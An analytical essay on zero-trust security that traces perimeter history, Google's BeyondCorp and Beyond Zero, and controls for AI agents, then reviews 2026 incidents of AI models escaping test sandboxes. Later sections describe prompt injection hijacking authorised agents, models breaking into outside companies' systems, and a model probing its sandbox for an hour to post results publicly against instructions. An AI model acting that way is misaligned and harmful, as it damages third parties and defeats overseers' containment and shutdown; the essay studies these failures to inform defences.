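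Some products sold as zero trust do not meet this standard. VMware cited its distributed firewall in claiming a zero-trust approach, but Peterson and Davie say that such a firewall does not really evaluate each transaction. If two programs encrypt their traffic, the firewall can detect only which port they are using, so it can allow or block the whole conversation but cannot pick out one forbidden request.

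However, the new unit of decision and the new evidence did not arrive together, and each had appeared before BeyondCorp:

| Design | What it judges | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | Packets and connections | Addresses and ports |
| Digital's file-transfer proxy, 1992 | Each file transfer | Which way the file crosses the boundary |
| Bellovin's distributed firewall, 1999 | Packets and connections | The sending machine's certificate |
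| BeyondCorp's access proxy | Each web request | The user, the device and the device's condition |

Digital's proxy checked individual actions but still depended on a boundary. Bellovin's design mostly replaced location with cryptographic identity, though it controlled connections rather than individual actions. BeyondCorp combined checks on individual actions with cryptographic identity and made them work together at a very large company. Describing zero trust as a check on every request also overstates what many organisations do, because NIST's third tenet lets them grant access for a whole session.

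### The end-to-end argument

Some people who consider zero trust a new model trace it to an older principle of network design. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Even if the network checks every packet, a disk or a computer's memory may damage the file, so the program has to compare the finished copy with the original. A more reliable network then only reduces how often the program has to repeat the copy. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that if a function needs the application's knowledge to work completely, the application should perform it, though a partial version in the network may still improve performance.

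"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example from MIT, where gateways joined several local networks and checked packets on each link. Programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable, but nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

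The owners of internal servers made a similar mistake when they relied on the firewall and neglected their own checks. The application may be the only component that can determine whether a particular employee is allowed to edit a particular document, so it has to check this whatever the firewall has done. Blumofe (2022), in *Zero Trust and the Fallacy of Secure Networks*, argues on these grounds that zero trust belongs at the endpoints and that VPNs and firewalls cannot implement it, and calls the common product label "Zero Trust Network Access" an oxymoron. Blumofe is chief technology officer of Akamai, which sells security services.

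The 1984 paper does not support so strict a conclusion. Saltzer and colleagues wanted applications to encrypt their own data because, if the network did it, the application would have to trust the network with the keys, the data would arrive at the receiving computer unprotected, and the application would still have to check who had sent it. But they thought a designer might also want the network to encrypt everything, to stop a misbehaving user or program from sending information out. They called this "one more firewall" and said that neither kind of encryption could fully replace the other.

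The comparison between errors and attacks also has limits. According to Peterson and Davie, Clark observed some twenty years later that the paper had assumed end systems would cooperate, which an infected laptop does not. A company also can't undo a theft by trying again, the way a program can resend a damaged file, so blocking some attacks before they reach an application is worth more than avoiding a few repeat transfers.

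It is also unclear whether an access proxy like Google's, which stands between the user and the application, counts as an endpoint. Clark and Blumenthal, in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, point out that the original paper divided a system into the communications network and everything else. That paper did not directly address servers between the two ends.

### The argument that zero trust is many small perimeters

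Bellovin's slides make the strongest case for continuity between the two models. They say that access proxies, instead of firewalls, now protect Google's servers from the internet, but that "the concept is the same". Rose and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters in some way, such as "micro-perimeters". Their architecture also keeps an implicit trust zone behind every enforcement point.

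Google's office network also supports this view. Ward and Beyer say that the unprivileged network used private addresses and that a strictly managed list controlled its traffic to the rest of Google. Osborn and colleagues report that the Trust Inferer, which rates each device, also determined which VLAN the device could use. VLANs are virtual networks that share physical equipment.

If zero trust consists of smaller perimeters, that explains why some old failures recur. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the proxy may reach whatever is behind it, and an intruder inside an implicit trust zone can attack everything else in the zone. The same view also explains why NIST accepts modern firewalls as enforcement points, contrary to Blumofe's claim that firewalls cannot implement zero trust.

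But smaller perimeters help only if each one requires better evidence than a network address. If a company puts a separate firewall in front of each of 20 databases and sets all of them to admit any internal address, an intruder on one office computer can still reach all 20.

Google's VLANs also worked differently from the old internal network. Google assigned a laptop to a VLAN only after the laptop presented its certificate, whereas the perimeter model had used a device's network location to decide whether to trust it.

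Bellovin recognises this difference. His slides describe Google as having fully achieved its aim for employees' devices, which are now truly mobile, while its servers still have something like a firewall in front of them. He calls the result "a low trust architecture". This is probably the best answer to the dispute. Google removed the perimeter as far as most employees could tell, and made it smaller and more selective around its servers.

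Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sees trust decisions moving steadily closer to the actions they govern, from the network boundary to the individual request. This description covers both models and fits most of the mechanisms in the first table, but moving the decision alone would not have stopped the intruder with the 20 databases.

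### Where the trust went

Bellovin asks whether zero trust is really "ε trust", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity, and lists what an organisation still has to trust. It relies on the certificate authority, and the people who run it, to issue certificates only to the right users and devices. It also relies on the databases that record who may do what, and on the server that collects the logs, because an intruder who controls that server can hide failed break-ins.

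BeyondCorp and NIST's model add the identity provider, the policy engine, the device inventory and the chip that holds a laptop's private key. This core is much smaller than the 30,000 machines on Digital's internal network, but most of its parts are far more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary office computer.

On the open network of the invented company with 1,000 machines and 200 services, an intruder who took over any machine could reach every service, and this happened almost every year. Suppose the company now limits an ordinary account to 12 services but depends on four core systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised, exposing all 200 services, is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4 per cent a year, so the company can expect this about once in 25 years.

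That estimate is probably too favorable to zero trust, because attackers know the core is valuable and will concentrate on it. If the company rents its identity provider, an intruder there may also reach many other customers, as the thieves who used Microsoft's signing key did. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that an attacker needs to defeat only one of the four systems. Google usually requires a suitable device as well as a valid token, so an attacker might need to defeat two.

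The case for accepting this concentration is almost the same as the original case for firewalls, that an organisation can guard a few machines better than thousands. Bellovin says that Google's most critical components, the access proxies, are also the most standardised and so the easiest to get right. But an intruder who controls the policy engine can approve requests and may leave nothing unusual in the logs. In the 1990s, an intruder who got past a gateway still had to find a weakness in each machine inside, or a machine that trusted the one already taken.

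Bellovin's slides suggest ways to limit the damage. The certificate authority can stay disconnected from the network, and users can keep their private keys on a smart card or similar hardware. Authorisation is harder to arrange. A central system is a single point of failure, but if every application keeps its own list, an employee who leaves is hard to cut off.

Bellovin would have the central system control who may use a database, and the database itself control which rows and columns each user can see. If an attacker takes over the central system and gives a salesperson access to the personnel database, the database can still block access to the salaries. Google divides access control in much the same way.

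### Running both models at once

Rose and colleagues think it unlikely that any large organisation can move to zero trust in a single round of equipment replacement, and that building a network from scratch is rarely practical for an organisation that already has one. The systems that manage identities, devices and logs therefore have to work with both models.

According to Osborn and colleagues, Google's first zero-trust access policy copied the rules of its existing perimeter, which relied on network addresses. Google applied this policy to untrusted devices and left devices on privileged networks alone. As it learned more about each device, it replaced the address rules with trust tiers.

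This was a sensible way to avoid disruption, but it delayed much of the benefit. If staff can reach a payroll application both through the access proxy and directly from the old network, an intruder on the old network can bypass the proxy. The new checks fully protect the application only once the company closes the old path.

Some uses of firewalls will outlast the transition. A public website has to serve visitors who have no account, so it cannot authenticate them, and Rose and colleagues say the tenets of zero trust do not directly apply to it. Firewalls also protect against faulty software. Bellovin warned in 1994 that "the best cryptography in the world will not guard against buggy code", and the 2023 slides repeat the point. An access proxy can also shield a faulty program from outsiders, which is another reason to regard it as a kind of firewall.

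The hardest cases are devices that cannot prove their identity. Bellovin mentions older software and many internet telephones that do not support encryption. Osborn and colleagues found that it could be infeasible to install and maintain certificates on Internet of Things devices, which are everyday objects with a network connection, and suggested giving them an exception and their own trust tier. Google's staff also had to set some details for printers by hand because they could not customise printers as they could laptops.

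Suppose a company has an old printer that cannot hold a certificate. The network can recognise it only by its hardware address, and Rose and colleagues warn that another machine can copy such an address. The company puts the printer on its own VLAN, and a firewall lets it exchange data only with the print server. For this one device, the company still accepts an address as proof of identity. An intruder who copies the address can get onto the printer's VLAN, but from there the firewall lets them connect only to the print server.

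## AI agents with valid credentials, 2025 to 2026

Zero trust checks who is making a request and from what device, but it cannot directly check whether anyone intended the request. This gap was usually tolerable with human users, because an employee who opens a file has normally decided to open it. An AI agent can have a genuine identity, run on an approved laptop, and still make a request that neither its user nor the user's employer intended.

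### How an authorised agent goes wrong

Suppose the engineer who uses Google's code review site has an AI agent on the same laptop and asks it to fix a bug. The agent reads the bug report, where an outsider has hidden a sentence telling it to fetch unreleased source code and post it on a public website. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow them. If the agent obeys, it requests the code with the engineer's token and the laptop's certificate, and all four of the access proxy's checks pass.

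The same thing can happen without an attacker. An agent may misunderstand its instructions and delete the wrong data, or it may pursue its task in a way nobody would have approved, such as by using an administrator's key left in a configuration file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, warns of both and adds that agents with broad instructions can unpredictably try many routes to a goal.

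Tallam relates the problem to an old one in computer security, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority has tricked it. Any agent that acts for someone else could become one.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) explains why the usual defences don't stop a "hijacked authorized agent". The agent passes login checks because its credentials are real, and file permissions let it do whatever the user may do. A network monitor cannot read the encrypted traffic between the agent and its language model, so stolen data can leave in that traffic. A sandbox must allow access to the files, tools and connections that the task requires.

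An intruder who controlled an engineer's laptop could already pass BeyondCorp's checks, but had to break into the laptop first. To misuse an agent's access, an attacker may only need to put text where the agent will read it.

### Giving agents their own identities

Many agents don't have identities of their own. According to NIST, users often give agents their passwords, and developers often give them long-lived API keys, which are secret strings that work for anyone who presents them. An agent may also run under its user's account on a laptop, so the logs can't show whether the user or the agent took an action.

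Valente and Zalewski use the term "ambient authority" for an AI agent having all of its user's permissions, often including some the user doesn't need. This resembles the ambient privilege of Google's old office network.

NIST's specialists recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it, and short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. For example, a token might identify an invoicing agent as acting for Alice and let it read the March invoices for ten minutes. If someone hijacks the agent, the token exposes only those invoices, and the log records that the agent opened them. However, the token can't prevent the agent from sending those invoices to the wrong person.

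NIST has not yet produced a standard for this. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the institute began a wider programme on agents in February. The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed building example systems from commercial products, as NIST had done for zero trust. Their paper consists largely of questions, and some are fundamental:

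- How can an organisation set least privilege for an agent when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- How might an agent convey the intent of an action?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?

The proposal covers agents that an organisation runs itself and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

Galluzzo (2026) said in a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that there were over 600 formal responses. NIST had separately asked for advice on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson wanted unique credentials for agents, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Okta and Cloudflare sell access-control services, so their support is unsurprising.

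In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which apply to agents as well as people. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the institute's blog series in October. But the demonstration project was still only planned in November, and its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said the government had no unified way to identify agents across its own agencies.

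A company could instead make the agent ask its user before every action. NIST's specialists warn that this leads to consent fatigue, in which users click "allow" without reading so that the agent can continue. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim approves one. A company therefore needs to decide which actions require the user's approval.

### Beyond Zero

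Google's proposed answer is Beyond Zero, which Valente and Zalewski described in a May 2026 paper in the magazine ACM Queue. BeyondCorp mainly decides whether a person on a particular device may use an application, while Beyond Zero decides whether a person or agent may perform one action on one resource, such as reading a particular document. The same decision applies whether the request comes from a web page, another program or the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

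The design has a "floor" of fixed rules that always apply and, above it, an AI reasoning engine that runs when an action looks unusual or risky. Valente and Zalewski keep the fixed rules partly because it is hard to verify in advance what a fully dynamic system will allow.

Four components work together:

1. **Autonomous Governance** uses AI to build a model of the company from personnel records, project records and its documents. The model records who each person is, which human controls each agent, what everyone is working on, and how sensitive each document is.
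2. **Event Intake** collects records of activity from servers and laptops. For agents, it also collects their prompts, plans and use of tools.
3. **The Reasoning Engine** allows an action, denies it or issues a challenge. It makes fast decisions by comparing facts worked out in advance with the rules. A slower analysis looks for patterns, such as an employee opening 500 per cent more files than colleagues.
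4. **The Challenge Infrastructure** carries out challenges and containments. A challenge asks for more evidence, such as a written reason, a touch of a security key, a selfie or a manager's approval. A containment takes away some or all of a user's access. In AI safety, "containment" usually means something else, limiting what an AI system can reach or affect.

Like BeyondCorp's Trust Inferer, Autonomous Governance determines many facts before anyone makes a request. But the Trust Inferer handles facts like the operating system version, while Autonomous Governance has to assess what a document is about and whether it relates to someone's job.

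In one of the paper's examples, a system administrator logs in normally but looks up basic questions about the system in another window. The account then performs several operations so quickly that an agent is probably involved. The engine combines the two signals, stops a high-risk operation and prompts the user to touch the security key. This would stop a thief who had the administrator's password but not the key. It would be less effective against a misdirected agent if the real administrator touched the key out of habit.

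### The SalesGenie example

Valente and Zalewski show the difference from BeyondCorp with a hypothetical agent, SalesGenie, that is allowed to read sales reports. A salesperson prompts it, and it tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document in Google Drive.

| Check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BeyondCorp | The device certificate and both identities are valid, and both the agent and the user may read sales reports | Allow |
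| Beyond Zero: who is asking | The user handles only financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open unrelated material | Higher risk score |
| Beyond Zero: what they want | The document has the highest sensitivity rating, and normally only the strategy and finance teams open it | A stricter rule applies |
| Beyond Zero: the rule | Such documents require a relevant work assignment, and the user has none | Two challenges |

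In the first challenge, the user must confirm that they intended the agent's request, and can stop it if the agent made a mistake or followed an injected instruction. The user must then get approval from the team that owns the document, which helps if the user is acting dishonestly. Meanwhile, the slower analysis may show that the user has been trying to take data out of the company. If the user also fails the challenges, Google revokes their access, usually without a human taking part in the decision.

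The example makes the older design look somewhat weaker than it was. Under BeyondCorp, Google let the application control access to particular documents, and Drive has sharing settings for each file. SalesGenie can therefore reach a file only if its settings already give the agent or its user access. Beyond Zero would help most with documents that someone has shared too widely.

The decisive check is also a fixed rule. The AI helped mainly at an earlier step, when it rated the document's sensitivity and worked out the user's assignments. Without AI, someone would have had to record those facts by hand and keep them current.

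The paper includes no measurements of how many harmful requests the system catches, how often it interrupts legitimate work or what it costs. In July 2026 Adkins and Ramamoorthy wrote, without giving figures, that early prototypes and deployments were improving detection of access abuse. They promised more papers with implementation data, but none appears to have come out by early December.

InfoQ's news report on Valente and Zalewski's paper notes that Google has set no dates for these. It also quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design software company Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and points out that Google has not built all the components.

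Even if the design works, other companies would find it hard to copy, because their software suppliers would have to let an outside policy engine allow or block each action inside the suppliers' products. Valente and Zalewski call for standards that would make this possible, and for a common way to label each request with the agent, the controlling user and the task.

### Checking an agent's behaviour on a supercomputer

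Academic researchers have published smaller designs with more evidence. Li and colleagues built AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that many research groups share. An agent on such a machine typically inherits its user's access to the files of all the user's projects.

AEGIS gives each agent a profile of what its task requires. A genetics job, for example, might be allowed to read one project's files, run three named programs and contact only its language model. Software in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes, and sends a signed report every second. A central verifier compares the report with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent, cut it off from shared files, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

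The verifier also compares the activity of different agents. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert, because the two may be passing stolen data between projects.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on four attacks. Three hid instructions for the agent, one in shared research data, one in a temporary folder that other users could write to, and one in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one hijacked agent collected data and another sent it out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay was mostly due to the test's design, since the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval.

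On recorded versions of the same attacks, a monitor for data leaks, a file-auditing system and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four. A system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but only with an optional layer that recognises known injection patterns and is off by default. Without that layer, AEGIS missed the compromised tool.

In the live trials, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. That is enough to hold a password, though it is only a tiny part of a research dataset.

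AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/42)). At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions a day would set off about 70 false alarms daily.

AEGIS depends on the quality of its profiles. It can detect a genetics agent opening another project's files, but an agent that falsifies results in a file it is supposed to edit stays within its profile. Users can write profiles themselves, start from templates or have a language model derive them from a description of the task. Li and colleagues say people still need to review the profiles where security matters most.

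### Permissions that follow a chain of delegation

Agents also pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to say whose permissions should apply. Tallam argues that existing policy engines usually consider only the most recent caller. In Tallam's design, an agent may do only what everyone before it in the chain may also do. In symbols, for a user, a planning agent and an executing agent:

permissions in force = P(user) ∩ P(planner) ∩ P(executor)

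Suppose Alice is allowed to read and edit customer and payroll records. She lets a planning agent read both, and the planner calls a second agent to update a customer's address. The second agent's credential allows it to read and edit customer records. The only permission that Alice, the planner and the second agent all have is reading customer records, so the edit fails. If Alice wants the address changed, she has to give the planner permission to edit customer records.

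The design can also base decisions on what an agent has already done. For example, it might let an agent send email outside the company until the agent reads a confidential file. A system that evaluates each request separately would allow both steps, even though together they leak the file. In tests of the decision-making code, the permission rule held on every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the whole design with working agents.

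In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) consider what should happen when an agent is compromised after delegating work. If agent A delegates to B, which delegates to C, and an attacker then takes control of A, the credentials of B and C are still valid. An ordinary check would therefore let C continue with work that A may have corrupted.

Khan and Syed distinguish D, the most that an agent's delegation allows, from E(t), what the agent may do at time t. Their basic rule is E(t) ⊆ D, so a change in circumstances can reduce an agent's permissions but never expand them beyond the original grant. When a security system reports that A is compromised, the policy can shrink E(t) for C without cancelling C's credentials. A warning about C can also restrict A and B, but only for work that depends on C. If required security information is missing or out of date, the policy denies the request by default.

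Khan and Syed work through examples on paper and do not test a running system. They also assume that something else will detect the compromise and report it in time, which may be the hardest part. At Target, the alerts went off and nobody acted on them. Khan and Syed's rules would automate the response but would not make the alerts more accurate.

### When the AI judge is wrong or misled

A common objection to Beyond Zero is that AI is too unpredictable to control access. A commenter quoted in the InfoQ report said, "Non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." The same request might succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon, and an auditor might be unable to find out why.

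*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests a group of AI agents that do the work of NIST's policy engine. Agents that check identity, certificates and threats can each refuse a request outright, while others contribute to a trust score. The researchers made the decisions more predictable by always taking the language model's most probable output, but the system still got 5.0 per cent of their test scenarios wrong.

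Even a much better judge would mostly challenge harmless requests, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a company's agents make a million requests a day and 100 are harmful. A judge that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly challenges 1 per cent of the rest will issue 95 justified challenges and about 10,000 unjustified ones. Fewer than one challenge in 100 would involve a harmful request, and staff would soon learn to click through them without checking.

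An attacker may also be able to mislead the judge. Beyond Zero's engine uses the agent's prompts and plans, which may contain the same injected text that misled the agent. That text could include a false statement that the user has already approved the request.

The fixed rules are the main reply, and a good one, to the claim that Google would let an AI decide everything. If the AI can only add restrictions, an attacker who completely fools it still faces every fixed rule. The AI can then delay legitimate work or miss an attack by mistake, but it cannot approve something the rules forbid.

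It does not fully cover the paper's own design, though. The fixed rules use labels that AI produces, so if the AI had rated SalesGenie's strategy document as routine, the rule about work assignments would not have applied. Valente and Zalewski also imagine a mature system that skips security-key touches when the same person appears at the usual time and place. The AI would then be removing a check, partly on the basis of location.

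Tallam and Khan and Syed keep the language model out of the final decision. In both designs, an injected instruction may change what the agent tries to do, but it cannot give the agent permissions it lacks. However, fixed policies may miss misuse that nobody foresaw, which is why Google wants a reasoning engine.

### Monitoring the staff

To assess whether a request fits someone's work, Beyond Zero needs extensive data about that person, drawn from their personnel files, assignments, sharing habits and laptop activity. In the example of the administrator, looking up a basic question counts as a sign of risk, although conscientious administrators routinely look things up. Employees may also have to take a selfie or explain in writing why they need a file.

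Companies already collect much of this data. Under NIST's seventh tenet, they should gather as much information as possible, and many run software to detect data leaks. Valente and Zalewski also argue that better context would mean fewer interruptions for honest staff. But using the records to continuously judge each person's behaviour is more intrusive than keeping them in case of an investigation, and the paper proposes no limits on who may see the results or how long the company keeps them.

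The records can also be wrong. If an employee changes teams and nobody updates the list of assignments, the system may treat the new work as suspicious. That mistake could raise the employee's own risk score, whereas an error in Google's device inventory could lower a laptop's trust tier.

### How new action-level authorisation is

Checking each action is also much older than AI agents. Tallam traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder, who argued in the 1970s that a system should check every access to every object and give each program only the privileges it needs. The rule that permissions can only shrink as one program passes them to another comes from research on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that grant access to a particular resource. Digital's file-transfer proxy checked individual transfers in 1992.

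Google adopted the practice before the paper was published. In a comment that InfoQ quotes, Valente wrote that the company had built continuous authorisation of every action long before others did, and that it "seemed like overkill at first".

Tallam accepts that the principles are old and claims only to apply them to a new kind of system. An agent may act for a chain of people and programs, and it can combine harmless steps into a harmful result, so checking each access separately is no longer enough.

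Beyond Zero may be new in a more practical way. Companies could have written rules for every document and every employee decades ago, but few could have maintained them, as AstraZeneca's undocumented firewall rules suggest. If AI can keep millions of labels accurate, companies could use controls that were previously too much work to maintain. Google has not yet published the error rate of its labels.

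## Confining AI systems: what the network history shows

Designs like Beyond Zero govern agents that work on a company's network. While a model is still being trained or tested, developers often run it in a sandbox to keep it from reaching anything outside, which is what "AI containment" usually means. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model had got past a boundary the company was relying on. They published enough detail to check which of the four perimeter assumptions had recurred.

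### The 2026 incidents

In July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test could measure their full ability, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's reports by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, traces the escape to a shared internal service that supplied software components. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

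Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents. It found a fourth in August. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all four but examines the first three in more depth.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. An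 internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, describes a similar case at Meta. A model under development hacked an outside system because an independent testing company's configuration error had given the model internet access.

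OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task in a restricted training environment sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

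### Which assumptions came back

The assumption that all traffic passes through the gateway recurred almost unchanged in AI testing. The test environments at Anthropic's partner had a route to the internet that Anthropic did not know about, much like AT&T's forgotten link. The fourth incident dates from January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a whole set of transcripts. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. It has also signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

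OpenAI's boundary failed differently. Both escapes went through internal services that the research environment relied on, so the gateway had failed to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of a service. Ranum's tunnelling had exploited the same weakness in firewalls.

The assumption that insiders are safe is harder to find here, because developers put a model in a sandbox when they don't fully trust it. But they had trusted its surroundings, including services that many isolated tasks shared. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the permanent access rights that Banks blamed for much of the damage at Maersk.

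OpenAI and Anthropic had also run their hacking tests with safeguards reduced or switched off. That is reasonable in a sealed environment, since a test with safeguards on would not measure what the model can do. But it made the tests more dependent on the environment's boundary, because fewer protections remained if the boundary failed.

An AI model has also relied on network location as evidence, as perimeter firewalls did. During an exercise, Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. None of the prompts had specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

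Mythos 5 is a more troubling case. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found that clearer evidence to the contrary did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This false belief therefore explains less of its behaviour than Anthropic first thought, and Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

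### The argument from analogy

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos responded to the disclosures by arguing that the lessons are old ones. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, calls the Hugging Face breach mainly a containment story and holds that thirty-year-old security fundamentals still decide how such cases turn out. The argument from network history can be set out like this:

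1. Boundaries acquire openings that the people responsible for them don't notice.
2. When something gets through an opening, whatever is trusted on the other side determines how much damage it does.
3. Therefore, anyone who relies on a boundary should design for its failure.

The 2026 record supports the claim about unnoticed openings, and some of the best evidence comes from developers who looked for them on purpose. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its rebuilt enclosure. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Unlike the openings at Bell Labs in 1988, these did not result from neglect, since OpenAI had rebuilt the enclosure after a public failure specifically to hold such models.

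This evidence doesn't show how often openings occur, because developers disclose the escapes they find but nobody publishes the number of sandboxes that held. Failures also cluster. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, but all seven used environments from one partner, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to seven independent ones.

The claim about damage needs more adjustment. It fits what happened inside OpenAI, where models that had escaped their sandboxes reached other research systems, but not what happened at Hugging Face or at the companies that Claude attacked. The damage there depended on how well those organizations had secured their own systems, and the developer could do nothing about that in advance.

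### Keeping something in

A company that no longer trusts its firewall can put an access proxy in front of each application, as Google did, because it owns the systems that the firewall protects. The systems that a sandbox protects from a model mostly belong to other people. OpenAI can divide its research network into smaller zones, but it cannot make every company on the internet verify who is making each request. Zero trust can therefore limit the damage from an escape only as far as other organizations have adopted it, and even US government agencies with a legal deadline are years behind.

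The reversal also gives the developer some advantages. A company with a firewall cannot count, observe or switch off its attackers, whereas a developer knows which model is in the sandbox, can record everything it does, and runs the computers it depends on. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if that system goes down. The halt happens in the equipment that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. 日本時事新聞 reports that the 35-second delay arises because the equipment stores permissions and rechecks them only at intervals, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

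Deciding to halt an AI system takes much longer than halting it. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An escape could therefore last about an hour even if everyone follows the rules. Anthropic's seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so a pause after an hour would have interrupted them, though not necessarily before the first harmful act. It would be too late to stop something as fast as NotPetya, which took seven minutes at Maersk.

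Zero trust depends on evidence about whoever makes a request, but a certificate can prove only which model is running, not what its aims are. Behavioural tests are the nearest substitute for that missing evidence, which matters most. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's, and the company has since built a simulated version of the incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent.

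In that test, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet. Google's device inventory avoided this problem because a laptop has the same patches installed whether or not anyone is checking.

Under BeyondCorp, a device got more access as Google gathered more evidence that the device could be trusted. OpenAI instead bases its strictest rules on a model's ability, perhaps because ability is easier to test than intent. It puts its Astra models under the strictest isolation because they may be capable of very serious cyber attacks, regardless of how they have behaved so far.

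The most important difference between a company network and a training sandbox may be that the sandbox needs far fewer legitimate connections. A company's firewall needs openings for staff, suppliers and partners, while a sandbox has no sales staff or suppliers to connect. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, in what it calls an "offline world". Because research needs so few exceptions, a strict boundary is practical there, though it never was for a whole company.

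Even so, the few connections that remain need careful attention, as the July escape showed. The boundary also has to be stronger when a model tries harder to get past it. OpenAI describes an internal model that was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The model also read a project's general instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results. Earlier models had also looked for a way out but had given up.

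### A hardened network without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) measures what current models can do to a network once they are on it. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. Its builders added stronger security controls than in earlier tests and did not plant a way to break in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

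| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

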